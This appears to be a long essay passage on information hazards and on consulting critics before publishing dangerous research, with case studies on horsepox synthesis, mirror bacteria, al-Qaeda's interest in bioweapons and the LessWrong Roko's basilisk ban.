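The post's author objects more broadly that people who defied the majority, such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, have done a great deal of good. The author argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, from the wish to fit in to the threat of losing funding or going to prison, and that a principle of conformity would add to it. The author recommends arguing about specific harms instead. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon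 Papers, a secret record that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. If he had imagined a vote among the people cleared to read the papers, he would presumably have lost it and kept quiet. They reply that people may remember successful defiance better than failures, and that a vote that included outsiders might have gone Ellsberg's way. They add that the curse could be real even if it has done good overall by offsetting excessive deference.

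Ellsberg's case fits the model badly, though. As another commenter observes, many of the people who kept quiet had taken part in what the papers exposed. The model assumes that everyone wants what is best for the public and differs only in judgement, so other people's silence is evidence that publication would do harm. Silence from people who would be embarrassed by publication is not evidence of harm, and a would-be whistleblower can reasonably ignore it. A scientist has much less justification for ignoring peers who have nothing to hide and simply think that a method is too dangerous to print.

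The case of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, is harder. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had kept it secret. The magazine's staff pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed secrecy let a small security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. They knew publishing it might help other countries build the bomb. The governments did have an interest in secrecy, but the information was also dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether the magazine was right. A wider vote wouldn't have settled the matter in advance either, because voters can't examine a secret design without ending the secrecy. They could, however, have said whether they wanted magazines to print such things.

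Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that ordinary institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if a computer model warns of side effects, because many later tests exist to catch them. Markets similarly rely on entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think worthless. Armstrong expects the curse to do most damage where such safeguards are missing, which he thinks is likely with rare extreme disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. Publishing a dangerous method can involve all of these, and a published paper reaches its readers without any further testing.

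### The decision to publish the horsepox paper

Horsepox does not make people ill, but it is a close relative of smallpox, which a global vaccination campaign had wiped out by 1980. A team led by David Evans of the University of Alberta succeeded in building the horsepox virus in 2016. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company, paid for the work and hoped to sell horsepox as a safer smallpox vaccine. NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018) gives the most detailed account of how the team's paper reached print.

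Evans sat on the World Health Organization (WHO) committee that oversees research on the last stocks of smallpox. In 2015 he disclosed to a separate WHO working group that he was discussing a contract with a company interested in synthesising a pox virus. The committee learned of the project in November 2016, when he announced at its annual meeting that he had already made horsepox. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist attending for the first time, called it "a unilateral act". Tonix issued a press release the following March, and the journal *Science* brought the story to a wide audience in July, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018). By the time the full paper came out in January 2018, the idea was public, and journals had been able to control only the release of the details.

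Two leading journals rejected the paper, and at least one journal that turned it down noted that it would raise biosecurity concerns. *PLOS ONE* accepted it after sending it to a special committee for research that might endanger the public. The chairman, Grant McFadden, was a pox virus expert who also served on the WHO committee and knew Evans well. He and about half a dozen colleagues discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks and asked no outside security experts for advice. McFadden said everyone who gave a view thought the scientific value outweighed the concerns. Several outsiders wrote to the journal to object, and one asked why it could not hold back some details while a broader discussion took place. Ron Atlas, a committee member, did not see the letters until a few days before publication and doubted they would have changed his opinion.

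A month later Gregory Lewis, who also led the review of information hazards in biotechnology, asked in the *Bulletin* whether the horsepox work was a case of the unilateralist's curse. *Horsepox synthesis* (Lewis 2018) describes the danger as one scientist out of 100 going ahead with research that ought to be left alone. Journals create a similar problem. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (Inglesby 2018) points out that many journals may reject a paper over its dangers, but its authors need only one to accept it. If each journal had an independent 16 percent chance of wrongly accepting a harmful paper, authors who tried up to three journals would succeed about 40 percent of the time, and those who tried up to ten would succeed about 82 percent of the time. Journals also reject papers for reasons unrelated to safety, so the two rejections are only weak evidence that other editors thought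 the horsepox paper too dangerous.

*PLOS Pathogens* later printed essays from both sides, which its editor introduces in Coyne (2018), *Horsepox*. Noyce and Evans (2018) defend themselves in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*. They say they told the WHO about their research interests, obtained every approval their institution required, commissioned a legal review, and had four Canadian federal agencies evaluate the paper. They also argue that the work still requires advanced training and facilities that few people have. In *Synthetic viruses*, Thiel (2018), the paper's academic editor, makes the case for the journal that published it. He quotes the committee's finding that the study gave no new information "specifically enabling the creation of a smallpox virus", and says that other researchers had already published the individual steps.

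Some independent experts partly agreed. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall concluded that such work would remain technically difficult even after publication, which limits who could misuse it. Gronvall was also one of Lewis' co-authors on the biotechnology review, so the disagreement was not simply between pox virologists and people who worry about biosecurity. But Endy said the paper contained things he wouldn't have known how to do. Critics also doubted the benefits. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case weaker. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* does report one benefit, which is that the paper prompted the government and the companies that make DNA to consider stricter screening, though news of the experiment might have been enough.

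In his best-known defence, Evans told the news service CIDRAP, in *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*, that many other scientists could have made a pox virus without a blueprint. If so, potential attackers learned less from the paper than its critics feared. But it also means that many people could have done the experiment and hadn't, and the unilateralist's curse is strongest in that situation. How much this should have worried Evans depends on why they hadn't done it. Some may have thought the work dangerous, and others may never have had a company offer to pay for it.

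Many people read the paper before it appeared, so it is also misleading to say that Evans decided alone. But their review was weak because of who they were. McFadden said that "everyone in the pox virus community pretty much knows everyone else", so the committee's members probably shared many assumptions, and their agreement counts for less than seven independent opinions would. Arturo Casadevall, who edits another journal, said that editors who understand the science can't necessarily judge how others might misuse it. Armstrong had noticed a similar problem in the earlier dispute over flu research, where scientists answered their critics by citing internal reviews and reviews by people with closely aligned priorities. Inglesby quotes Evans' view that the authorities who approved the work "may not have fully appreciated the significance" of it.

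A commercial interest further complicated the decision. Evans had known since 2014 that the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) held a natural sample of horsepox. He told NPR that the CDC would have supplied it for research, but that he feared forgotten restrictions on the sample might later prevent Tonix from selling a vaccine. The published paper described the only known specimen as "unavailable for investigation". Seth Lederman, the head of Tonix, said he hadn't known he could get a natural sample and would not have wanted to synthesise the virus if he had. Evans put this down to "some confusion", which was probably his own fault, and said he had thought the sample unsuitable for their goals.

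On Lederman's account, a conversation between two people who already knew about the project might have prevented the whole dispute with no risk of spreading information, provided it took place before the experiment. Inglesby thinks wider consultation at the design stage might have turned up the CDC sample. Lewis and colleagues also recommend looking for hazards before anyone does the work, when there is not yet a result that one person could publish.

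## Why claims of danger need critics

The people who cleared the horsepox paper for publication probably shared many of its authors' assumptions. Someone who disputed those assumptions might have told the authors more, but only after seeing at least part of the work. The argument for showing a possibly dangerous result to critics has four premises:

1. A judgement that something is dangerous, or that it is safe, can be mistaken.
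2. Informed people who disagree find mistakes that the people who made the judgement miss.
3. They can find them only in reasoning they can see.
4. Showing the reasoning to chosen critics costs less, in expected harm, than the mistakes would.

If all four premises are true, people who hold such a result should show it to some critics. This doesn't mean they should show it to everyone, because the last premise concerns only a few chosen people, and telling the public may do far more harm.

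### Mill and Longino

Much of this argument comes from the philosopher John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which defends free discussion. Mill starts from the fact that people make mistakes and can correct them only if someone shows them the facts and arguments. He expects some censors to say that they are suppressing an opinion because it is harmful, whether or not it is true. He replies that "The usefulness of an opinion is itself matter of opinion" and needs discussion as much as the opinion itself. The same goes for information hazards. Someone who calls a true result too dangerous to discuss is predicting its consequences, and nobody can check that prediction without discussing it.

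Mill makes an exception for geometry, where all the argument is on one side. He thinks most other subjects require people to weigh conflicting reasons. Many dangerous results involve both kinds of question. Whether an attack on a cipher works is close to a question in geometry, since a competent person can run it and see. But people have to weigh reasons to judge how much the attack would help criminals and how soon criminals would have found it anyway, and critics are most useful for these judgments.

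The four premises don't fully support Mill's conclusion that people should be free to write and publish everything, and Mill himself set a limit. He allows a newspaper to print that corn-dealers starve the poor, but he would let the law punish a man who says so to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house. The same words can be harmless to one audience and dangerous to another, which is also why critics should be chosen carefully. The example fits technical methods less well, because Mill worried about speakers who stir people up, while a method helps people who already want to do harm, perhaps years later. Printing a method is therefore riskier than describing it to a crowd, although Mill thought print was safer for the opinion about corn-dealers.

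The philosopher Helen Longino turned Mill's idea into a theory of how science works. She starts from the claim that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, 2002). People seldom notice their own assumptions. Eigi (2012) explains in *Two Millian Arguments* that critics with a different point of view can bring such an assumption to light, and its holders must then defend it, change it or give it up. In an argument about danger, the hidden assumption might be that attackers lack laboratory skill, or that nobody else is working on the problem.

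Longino gives four conditions for effective criticism. Critics need somewhere to present their objections, and the community has to change its views over time in response to them. The standards for judging arguments must be public. Participants need roughly equal intellectual authority, though people can lose it by refusing to engage with criticism. A confidential consultation can meet the first two conditions, and its organisers can publish their standards even if they can't publish the hazardous details. Equality is harder, because the people who hold the information decide whom to admit and how much to show them.

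### Can insiders do the criticising?

A research team could appoint one of its own members to argue the other side without adding any risk of a leak. Mill approved of the Catholic Church for hearing a "devil's advocate" before it declared anyone a saint, and he advised people with no opponents to imagine some. But he thought it was better to hear opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them", because only they will present the arguments in their most persuasive form. A colleague who plays the part also has much the same training as the rest of the team, and can't question an assumption that none of them has noticed.

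Mill also discusses a Church practice that resembles confidential review. Trusted clergy could read heretical books in order to answer them, while ordinary believers needed special permission. Mill asks how anyone can know that an answer is satisfactory if the objectors can never show that it isn't. He adds that, in practice, what the educated read will reach everyone else. He takes this as a reason to let people publish freely, but someone guarding a dangerous method would more sensibly take it as a reason to tell fewer people. The team can easily address his first complaint by letting the outside critic read its answer and say in writing whether it meets the objection.

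An internal devil's advocate is still worth having, if only to catch simple mistakes before anyone outside spends time on them, but outside critics are needed too.

Work by the philosopher Kevin Zollman gives a modest reason to consult critics separately at first. He modelled researchers who share evidence through different networks, and found that a ring, in which each hears only from two neighbours, was more likely to settle on the right hypothesis than a network in which everyone hears from everyone. The ring takes longer to agree, which gives a good but unpopular hypothesis time to gather support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the effect disappears in larger networks or when one hypothesis is clearly better than the other. Consulting critics separately also suits confidential work, since a critic who doesn't know who else has seen the result can't reveal their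 names.

### How much a critic has to see

Critics sometimes need only an abstract description. To judge whether a dangerous result would soon have come out anyway, a critic may need to know only what kind of result it is, what it cost and how many laboratories could do the same. But in the case of the supposedly new botulinum toxin, the mistakes concerned the genetic sequence and the response to existing antitoxins. No summary by the discoverers would have revealed these mistakes, and other laboratories needed the organism itself to find them.

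How much detail a critic needs depends on where the mistake might be, and the people holding the information often don't know that. They can reasonably start with an abstract version and let the critic ask for more by explaining how a particular detail could change the conclusion. If they refuse, the critic's verdict covers only what the critic saw, and they shouldn't present it as an endorsement of the rest.

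### The cost of a critic

Take again the invented result that raises the yearly chance of a disaster by either 0.02 or 0.05 percentage points, with equal probability. Its discoverers withhold it, and a perfect check would be worth 50 units a year, because it would let them publish if the lower figure is right. Real critics are less reliable. Suppose that when the lower figure is right, each critic has an independent 40 percent chance of proving it, and that no critic ever "proves" it wrongly. Each critic also has a 2 percent chance of leaking the result to attackers, which costs 500 units if the higher figure is right. The net gain from consulting *n* critics is then

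$$50\,(1-0.6^n) - 250\,(1-0.98^n).$$

The 250 is half of 500, because the higher figure is right half the time. The formula ignores the smaller harm from leaking the milder result. Consulting one critic gains 15 units, and consulting three gains the most, about 24.5. The gain is close to zero with eleven critics, and consulting twelve does more harm than good. The first few critics find most of the mistakes, while each additional one adds nearly as much risk as the one before.

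The calculation also shows when the fourth premise fails. If a leak would cause a loss of more than 2,000 units and everything else stayed the same, the risk of showing the result to even one critic would outweigh the benefit. The people holding such a result would have to show less of it or find more discreet critics.

Consulting only a small circle may lose less useful criticism than one would expect. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on pandemics and artificial intelligence, worked hard for nearly a decade to publish its reasoning. One of its leaders later struggled to recall a public comment from an unexpected source that had raised an important new point and changed the organisation's views. Most of the useful criticism came from a few well-informed people who followed its work closely. This is one leader's impression, and they granted that organisations may simply lose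 interest in outsiders once they have good contacts of their own.

Hostile critics may misreport what they saw as well as leak it. Misreporting is a bigger problem when the information is dangerous, because its holders may be unable to correct a false account without revealing the details. They can reduce the risk by agreeing on a public summary with the critic beforehand. Excluding all hostile critics would be a mistake, since they often have the strongest reason to look for faults.

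Critics who join the group can lose their independence. They get to know its members, may come to depend on them for work, and have a secret to protect. After a year or two, they may defend the group's judgements almost as readily as its founders do. Formal panels have the same problem on a larger scale. Holders of the information can bring in new critics for new questions and make sure that any fee doesn't depend on the verdict. It also helps if some critics stay outside and see only the public reasoning. They will miss some mistakes, but nobody can accuse them of having taken on the group's loyalties.

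### Kitcher and Fantl against open debate

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that Mill's reasons for valuing free speech count against some research. On his reading, Mill valued free speech because it helps people choose and pursue their own way of life, and some inquiries would make this harder for people who are already badly off. Kitcher has in mind studies of whether women or racial minorities are naturally less suited to certain roles. Suppose the evidence will probably be inconclusive, so that a careful reader would give the hypothesis a probability of about 0.5, but prejudice leads most people to treat it as nearly certain. The research will then revive old beliefs and reduce public support for the group. Evidence against the hypothesis would change little, so the group can expect to lose from the inquiry and has no prospect of gaining.

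Kitcher nevertheless rejects a ban, because it would let prejudiced people claim that officials were hiding an uncomfortable truth. He expects that withdrawing public money would backfire in the same way. He also doesn't expect much from self-restraint, because the researchers drawn to these subjects will find reasons to think that the argument doesn't apply to them.

Kitcher's critics doubt that even voluntary restraint would help. Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin argue that if conscientious researchers leave a field, those who care least about the consequences will remain. Kitcher replied that sometimes nobody else would do the work, and that in other cases conscientious scientists could still expose its errors. Eigi would instead apply Longino's conditions and refuse to accept research as knowledge if the researchers ignore criticism, which would not restrict anyone's speech. *Contemporary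 Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry* (2022) finds some of Kitcher's key premises unconvincing.

Kitcher's argument depends on the public being biased, so it counts much more against open debate than against a conversation with selected critics. A frightening claim based on thin evidence may also seem better supported than it is, so it is worth asking those critics before publication whether readers are likely to misunderstand it.

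The philosopher Jeremy Fantl rejects the idea that people should always listen with an open mind. *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (Fantl, 2024) defines open-mindedness towards an argument as a willingness to become less confident in your view if you spend time on the argument, find every step compelling and can't find a flaw. Fantl argues that you can sometimes know something controversial even when you can't answer an argument against it, much as you know that things move despite Zeno's arguments that they don't. If you know that an argument's conclusion is false, he reasons, you know that the argument is misleading and should disregard it.

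This challenges the first premise, since people who know that they are right can't be mistaken. But a team estimating small changes in the yearly risk of a disaster rarely knows that it is right. Fantl says that his advice is complete only for someone who can work out whether they have knowledge, and that his book offers little help with that. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, he considers three grounds for a duty to engage with opponents: the nature of argument, the good consequences, and the rights of the other person. He rejects all three as reasons for open-minded engagement in the cases he discusses. The four premises rely only on consequences, and ignoring critics has the worst consequences for people who wrongly believe that they know.

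Fantl is more useful on sham consultation. He points out that someone who debates with a closed mind must either hide it, which is deceptive, or admit it, which gives the other person little reason to take part. A laboratory that has already decided whether to publish shouldn't recruit critics for show. If the decision is still open, the laboratory should tell critics at the start what kind of finding would change it.

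### Choosing and briefing critics

Judging a claim of danger competently usually takes several people. The philosopher John Hardwig observed that in large physics experiments, no single participant fully understands the evidence for the result. Similarly, a claim about a dangerous pathogen may depend on virology, on what attackers can do and on how quickly a factory can make vaccine. An excellent virologist may be an amateur at judging what attackers can do.

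A critic is independent if they have no money, job or authorship that depends on the verdict. The best critic may be someone who would lose something if the holders were right, such as a scientist whose own project they want to stop. Critics also need discretion, which holders shouldn't confuse with loyalty. A person can disagree loudly with the holders' conclusion and still keep the details secret, and the best evidence that they will is that they have kept other people's secrets before.

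Critics should agree to take part before they learn anything sensitive, because they can't unlearn it. A scientist in the same field may be about to make the same discovery independently. Once she has seen the confidential version, she can't publish her own without people suspecting a breach of trust. The initial request should describe the subject in general terms, say how long the secrecy is likely to last and make it easy to refuse. For an idea hazard, even this may reveal too much, and those holding the information may have to begin with critics who already know the idea.

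Both sides should also agree in writing on what they may quote. A workable agreement would let the critic say publicly that she reviewed the claim, roughly how much she saw, and whether it persuaded her. It would also bar the holders from describing her as a supporter just because she took part.

If critics disagree with the final decision, the holders should offer to publish the disagreement under the critics' names. Many objections, such as "the authors have not shown that attackers could obtain the materials", don't reveal anything dangerous. Publishing them gives critics some credit for otherwise invisible work. It also shows the public that some of the people consulted were not convinced.

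### Should critics make contact first?

A critic may be an uninvited outsider. The moderators of one forum popular with effective altruists encourage people to contact an organisation before posting criticism of it, but don't ban people who skip this step. Outsiders often lack context and get things wrong, and people who read a criticism may never see the correction. Advance notice, with one suggestion being a week or two, lets the organisation prepare a reply to appear alongside the criticism. The critic doesn't have to accept the organisation's changes or get its approval before posting.

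Critics writing about information hazards have another reason to contact the holders of the information before publishing. A critic who works only from public sources may not realise that a sentence in the draft supplies a step attackers are missing. The holders can point it out so that the critic can remove it.

But several forum users object that such a norm would keep some criticism from appearing. Contacting an organisation takes effort and can lead to a long correspondence. An exception for critics whom the norm would discourage doesn't help much, because anyone who uses it looks lazy. One user would prefer to clear up misunderstandings in public, where readers who made the same mistake can follow the exchange. Critics may also fear retaliation. Another commenter mentions an organisation that promised confidentiality and then, apparently by accident, forwarded a draft to the very person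 the author wanted to keep it from.

These objections are stronger for claims of danger. An organisation that receives a hostile draft can call part of it hazardous, ask for more time and repeat the request until the critic gives up. So the norm should be narrow. It makes sense to expect notice from people who have had confidential access, and from anyone whose draft contains technical details that could help an attacker. People who criticise published reasoning, or the decision to keep something secret, shouldn't need to ask. If they do give notice, they should name a publication date, and the organisation should request cuts only to particular details, not to the argument.

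### The mirror life consultation

The debate about mirror life is a good test of these ideas because the researchers consulted privately before making their concerns public. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. All known life uses only one form of the building blocks of DNA and only one form of the building blocks of proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody can make one yet, but several groups had begun working towards it, partly out of curiosity and partly because mirror molecules break down slowly and might make long-lasting drugs.

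According to The New York Times (2024), the consultation began with Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who wrote about horsepox and information hazards. He had vaguely wondered whether mirror cells might be dangerous, and as they became more feasible, he took his concerns to biosecurity experts at Open Philanthropy. They brought together people working on mirror cells with immunologists, plant biologists and evolutionary biologists. The group spent weeks searching the scientific literature for evidence that would refute the worry. Vaughn Cooper, an evolutionary biologist in the group, said everyone had tried hard to "shoot it down" and nobody had managed it.

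A manuscript of Adamala, Agashe and colleagues' *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* carries the heading "Confidential: Not for Further Circulation". *Science* published the final version, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, in December 2024. It had a separate 299-page technical report and 38 authors. They warned that mirror bacteria might evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with few predators to stop them. They recommended that nobody create such organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous.

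This was much more convincing because of who took part. Adamala and colleagues report that most participants were sceptical at first, and that some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist, had called the idea "incredibly cool" but gave up her own work on it. People seldom abandon a favourite project because of a weak argument, so her decision suggests that the case for danger was strong.

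Still, the participants known to the public are mainly those who signed the article, and the author list wouldn't show whether anyone joined the discussions and remained unconvinced. Funding is another reason for caution. *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks*, a forum post announcing the work, says that Open Philanthropy helped to support it and, with several other donors, now supports the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which coordinates work on the risks. This doesn't make the scientists wrong, but it makes an assessment by people outside the project more valuable.

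The same post refers readers concerned about information hazards to the technical report's explanation of why its authors went public. They reasoned that building a mirror bacterium within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists, a large budget and unimpeded access to specialised supplies. Malicious people would find this very hard to do alone. They thought the greater danger was that well-meaning scientists and funders would develop the methods for them without realising the risk. A public warning would reach those scientists and funders while giving malicious people very little they could use.

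This reasoning is persuasive because of the timing. Funders can act on the warning now by refusing to pay, while attackers can't act on it for years. If the authors had kept quiet until the technology was nearly ready, the same warning would have helped attackers more and left everyone else less time. The general idea wasn't new either. One commenter on the announcement noted that the economist Robin Hanson had raised it fourteen years earlier. But the article drew far more attention to it, so an attention hazard remained.

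Publication also let people outside the group respond. The authors asked other experts to criticise their analysis and send evidence they had missed. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert who wasn't involved, told The New York Times that she agreed with their conclusion and called the way they had shared it "a role model of responsible science". In a statement from the Sainsbury Laboratory in Norwich, the plant scientist Nick Talbot, one of the authors, also defended raising the alarm potentially decades early. A more critical reader of the announcement pointed out that if countries with strict rules ban the research, it may move to countries with weak ones.

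In February 2025, the authors and others met at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA fifty years earlier. Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health that nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers then joined them in signing a statement against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it wouldn't pose severe risks. The two knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating it. They also described an independent study by the US National Academies, the sort of outside check the project needed.

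The scientists had still not settled where dangerous research begins. They want work on individual mirror proteins to continue because these can't reproduce, but those proteins are also among the parts a mirror bacterium would need. The statement also puts critics in an awkward position, because it calls for convincing evidence of safety while opposing the creation of the organism. Anyone who thinks the danger is exaggerated therefore has to argue from experiments on separate molecules.

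In January 2026 the campaign was still trying to persuade people. James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that a world with mirror bacteria "could be like living on Earth today without an immune system". One admirer of the campaign said that, in their experience, many mainstream biologists dismiss the subject as a non-issue when they hear of it. Those biologists might be right, but unless they give reasons, the authors can't use their objections to correct the analysis. The analysis is public, so sceptics can at least read it and say where they think it is wrong.

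### The newcomers' complaint

Newcomers to biosecurity in the effective altruism movement often have no such analysis to read. They complain that caution keeps them from learning how the field reaches its judgements and from contesting them. Open Philanthropy's staff, who controlled access to much of the movement's biosecurity community, were especially careful about information hazards and had little time. A newcomer who met one of them for an hour couldn't expect to learn how they assessed threats, let alone challenge their method.

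One researcher described a "gospel" of a few approved ideas that take up most of junior people's attention. People kept asking this researcher, "are you going to do PPE or UVC?" (protective equipment or germ-killing ultraviolet light), as if those were the only options. The researcher thought many other defensive measures deserved attention and that even experienced colleagues were reluctant to explore them. Mill warned that a belief nobody discusses becomes "a dead dogma, not a living truth". The approved ideas may well be good, but people who have never heard the case against them can't tell.

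Secrecy also makes it hard to compare problems. Someone deciding whether to work on pandemics or AI needs to know how likely each is to cause a catastrophe, but the movement discusses AI threats fairly openly and treats detailed pandemic scenarios as hazardous. Policy advocates who can't fully explain their recommendations also arouse suspicion, and according to the complaint, a backlash had already begun.

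Limiting discussion to chosen critics brings good advice from people who are already well informed, but it does little to produce their successors. The Open Philanthropy leader who had found public comments unhelpful also worried about how the next generation of informed critics would develop if all the substantive conversations took place in private.

The newcomers' own modest proposals include a written manual on what counts as hazardous, a trusted person whom anyone can text to ask whether a topic is safe to raise, and a secure forum for vetted members. The manual seems the most useful for producing critics, even if it errs on the side of caution. If it explains its reasons, newcomers can dispute those reasons, whereas a text reply might tell them only that a topic is off limits.

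## How to talk about a danger without giving the details

A newcomer who hears that a topic is off limits may not know whether to avoid the whole subject or only certain details. Leaving out the details is often enough. For example, people can argue about how many respirators a government should buy without describing the pathogen that worries them most.

A subject is usually safe to discuss in general terms if the people who might misuse the general idea already have it or can't do much with it, and if the audience can act without the details. The warning about mirror bacteria met both conditions, because malicious people couldn't do the work alone and funders could refuse to pay for it.

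Idea hazards, where the general idea is dangerous even without the details, are harder to discuss safely. Nonlinear, which helps to start projects meant to improve the long-term future, summarised much of the forum writing on information hazards. It quotes one writer who points out that seeing how something could in principle be misused may be much harder than misusing it in practice. If so, leaving out the details gives very little protection.

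One rule of thumb in the summary is to consider restricting information only if it is both powerful and rare. If it is powerful but already common knowledge, people should focus on controlling its use, as governments do with nuclear materials. This is a sensible way to avoid worrying about everything, but it doesn't account for attention hazards. Nonlinear gives the example of tampering with packaged medicine, which had long been feasible but started happening all at once when it was publicised.

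### How warnings attract attention

Someone who wants to do harm has to work out which of many possible methods are worth trying. Bostrom points out that public concern can shorten this search. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker knows of 200 methods, of which two would work, and can investigate only ten. If the attacker picks at random, the chance of finding one that works is about 10 percent. If experts publicly name the 20 methods that worry them most, without describing any, and both working methods are on the list, the chance rises to 76 percent. If they instead name only a broad class of 100 methods that includes both, it rises to 19 percent. A published list therefore helps attackers more when the experts are better at identifying the worst dangers.

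In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of al-Qaeda's leaders, wrote to the head of its military committee that the group had become aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" that they were simple to produce. Alan Cullison, a journalist, found the message on one of two computers he bought in Kabul, which the seller said had come from the committee head's office. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces the message and suggests that al-Zawahiri may have had in mind a 1997 television appearance by the American defence secretary.

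The memo is good evidence of what al-Zawahiri believed, since he was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to lie. It is weaker evidence that al-Qaeda would have remained uninterested without the warnings. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced the group's interest in weapons of mass destruction to a Japanese cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both accounts could be true if the attack interested al-Qaeda in unconventional weapons generally and the warnings drew its attention to biological ones.

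The claim that these weapons were easy to make caught al-Zawahiri's attention, but it was misleading. The programme's first scientist failed to obtain the organism he needed, and the Japanese cult had failed with much more money. Officials could have described how bad an attack would be without saying that the weapons were easy to make. But ease is part of the case for spending on defence, so they can't always leave it out. They can sometimes make that part of the argument only to the people who set the budgets.

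Withholding details can't entirely remove an attention hazard, because even a promise not to use a weapon can draw attention to it. Lewis and colleagues report that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that the weapons must be useful, then developed them and used them in the Second World War. This is hardly an argument against the treaty.

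### When suppression attracts attention

Trying to stop the discussion altogether can also spread the information more widely. This is called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a British intelligence officer's memoir, which he calls rather dull. It became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

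According to Nonlinear's summary, the effect occurs because people find censorship interesting whatever is hidden, take it as a sign that the information is worth having, and resent it. These reactions depend on somebody noticing the censorship, so the obvious precaution is to act quietly. Playing down the importance of the material and using an established procedure also help. The summary also mentions threats and bribes, which a forum or journal shouldn't use even if they work.

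Nobody knows how often suppression backfires, because successful suppression leaves nothing to write about. Most articles on the Streisand effect repeat the same ten or so examples. Quiet removal may work quite often. One forum commenter says that a large section of Reddit automatically deleted every post about the carmaker Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. This secrecy is also a reason to distrust quiet removal, because users can't object to a bad rule they don't know about.

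Lewis and colleagues warn against trying to make something secret at a late stage, because attackers can learn which approaches experts fear most from a loud argument over whether a result should have been published. Such an argument also rewards people who want notoriety or citations. Withdrawing a published paper may draw a lot of attention, which a researcher can avoid by leaving the method out of the first draft.

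### The ban at LessWrong

The best-known failure of this kind began in 2010, when a user called Roko used ideas from decision theory to argue, in a post on LessWrong, that a powerful future AI would have a reason to torture people who had imagined it but not helped create it. Most commenters replied that once the AI existed, it would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills people by looking at them, because hearing the argument supposedly put the hearer in danger.

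Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the site, called Roko an idiot in the comments, deleted the post and banned discussion of the subject for several years. The Alignment Forum's *Roko's Basilisk* describes the ban as part of a general policy against spreading potential information hazards.

Yudkowsky later explained on Reddit that he had not believed the argument. He was shocked that someone who thought people would be tortured for hearing his idea had promptly posted it on the public internet. He was also afraid that some other version of the argument might work, and he thought the obvious way to handle a possible information hazard was to keep it off the internet. He admitted that he should have made clear that his anger didn't mean he agreed with Roko.

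Other websites took up the story because it was forbidden. A commenter in *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama* (2022) blames RationalWiki, which was critical of LessWrong and ranked high in Google's results, so journalists writing about LessWrong kept finding it. The commenter is a LessWrong user and unlikely to be neutral, but RationalWiki's own article, *Roko's basilisk*, also attributes the spread to the Streisand effect.

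LessWrong's members mostly rejected the argument straight away, but many outsiders came to believe that the site had banned it because members accepted it. Deleting the post had removed the obvious place to see their objections, and the ban kept members from repeating them on the site, so rumours spread instead. Roko had written that one person was worried enough to have terrible nightmares, and this apparently grew into a newspaper's report of a rumour that a reader had suffered a nervous breakdown. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* attributes the line about nightmares to Yudkowsky, who was only quoting it. Other accounts presented the argument as a reason to give money to AI research, although Roko had meant it as a reason not to build that sort of AI.

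How Yudkowsky should have responded depends on how likely he thought it was that some version of the argument worked. If he considered that a serious possibility, he should have removed the post quietly and written to Roko in private, since scolding him publicly drew attention to the post. If he didn't, or later changed his mind, he had no good reason to keep the ban. He could have replaced the post with a short notice outlining why the argument fails and asking people not to publish ideas they believe will harm readers. Even a temporary ban could have had a review date and let members say publicly that they rejected the argument. Once other sites were discussing it freely, the ban mainly kept people from reading the rebuttal.

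The deletion itself is easier to defend. A moderator can restore a post after a week's thought but can't make people forget it. At least one person had reportedly found the idea very distressing. LessWrong also had many readers who enjoyed decision theory, so an open discussion there might well have produced a stronger version of the idea if one existed. Roko seemed to believe that the idea endangered its readers, so a moderator could fairly object to his posting it whether or not he was right. According to IFLScience, Roko later regretted the post.

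### Guidelines on reporting suicide

Unlike the LessWrong ban, guidelines for journalists on reporting suicide allow discussion of the subject but restrict detail and prominence. Under the current international version, from the World Health Organization and the International Association for Suicide Prevention, journalists should not describe the method or the site, make the death the top story or use sensational headlines. They should say where people can get help and report how others have coped with a crisis, because such stories may prevent suicides. Part of the danger here is what Bostrom calls an "evocation hazard", in which a vivid description sets off harmful mental processes that a dry account of the same facts would not.

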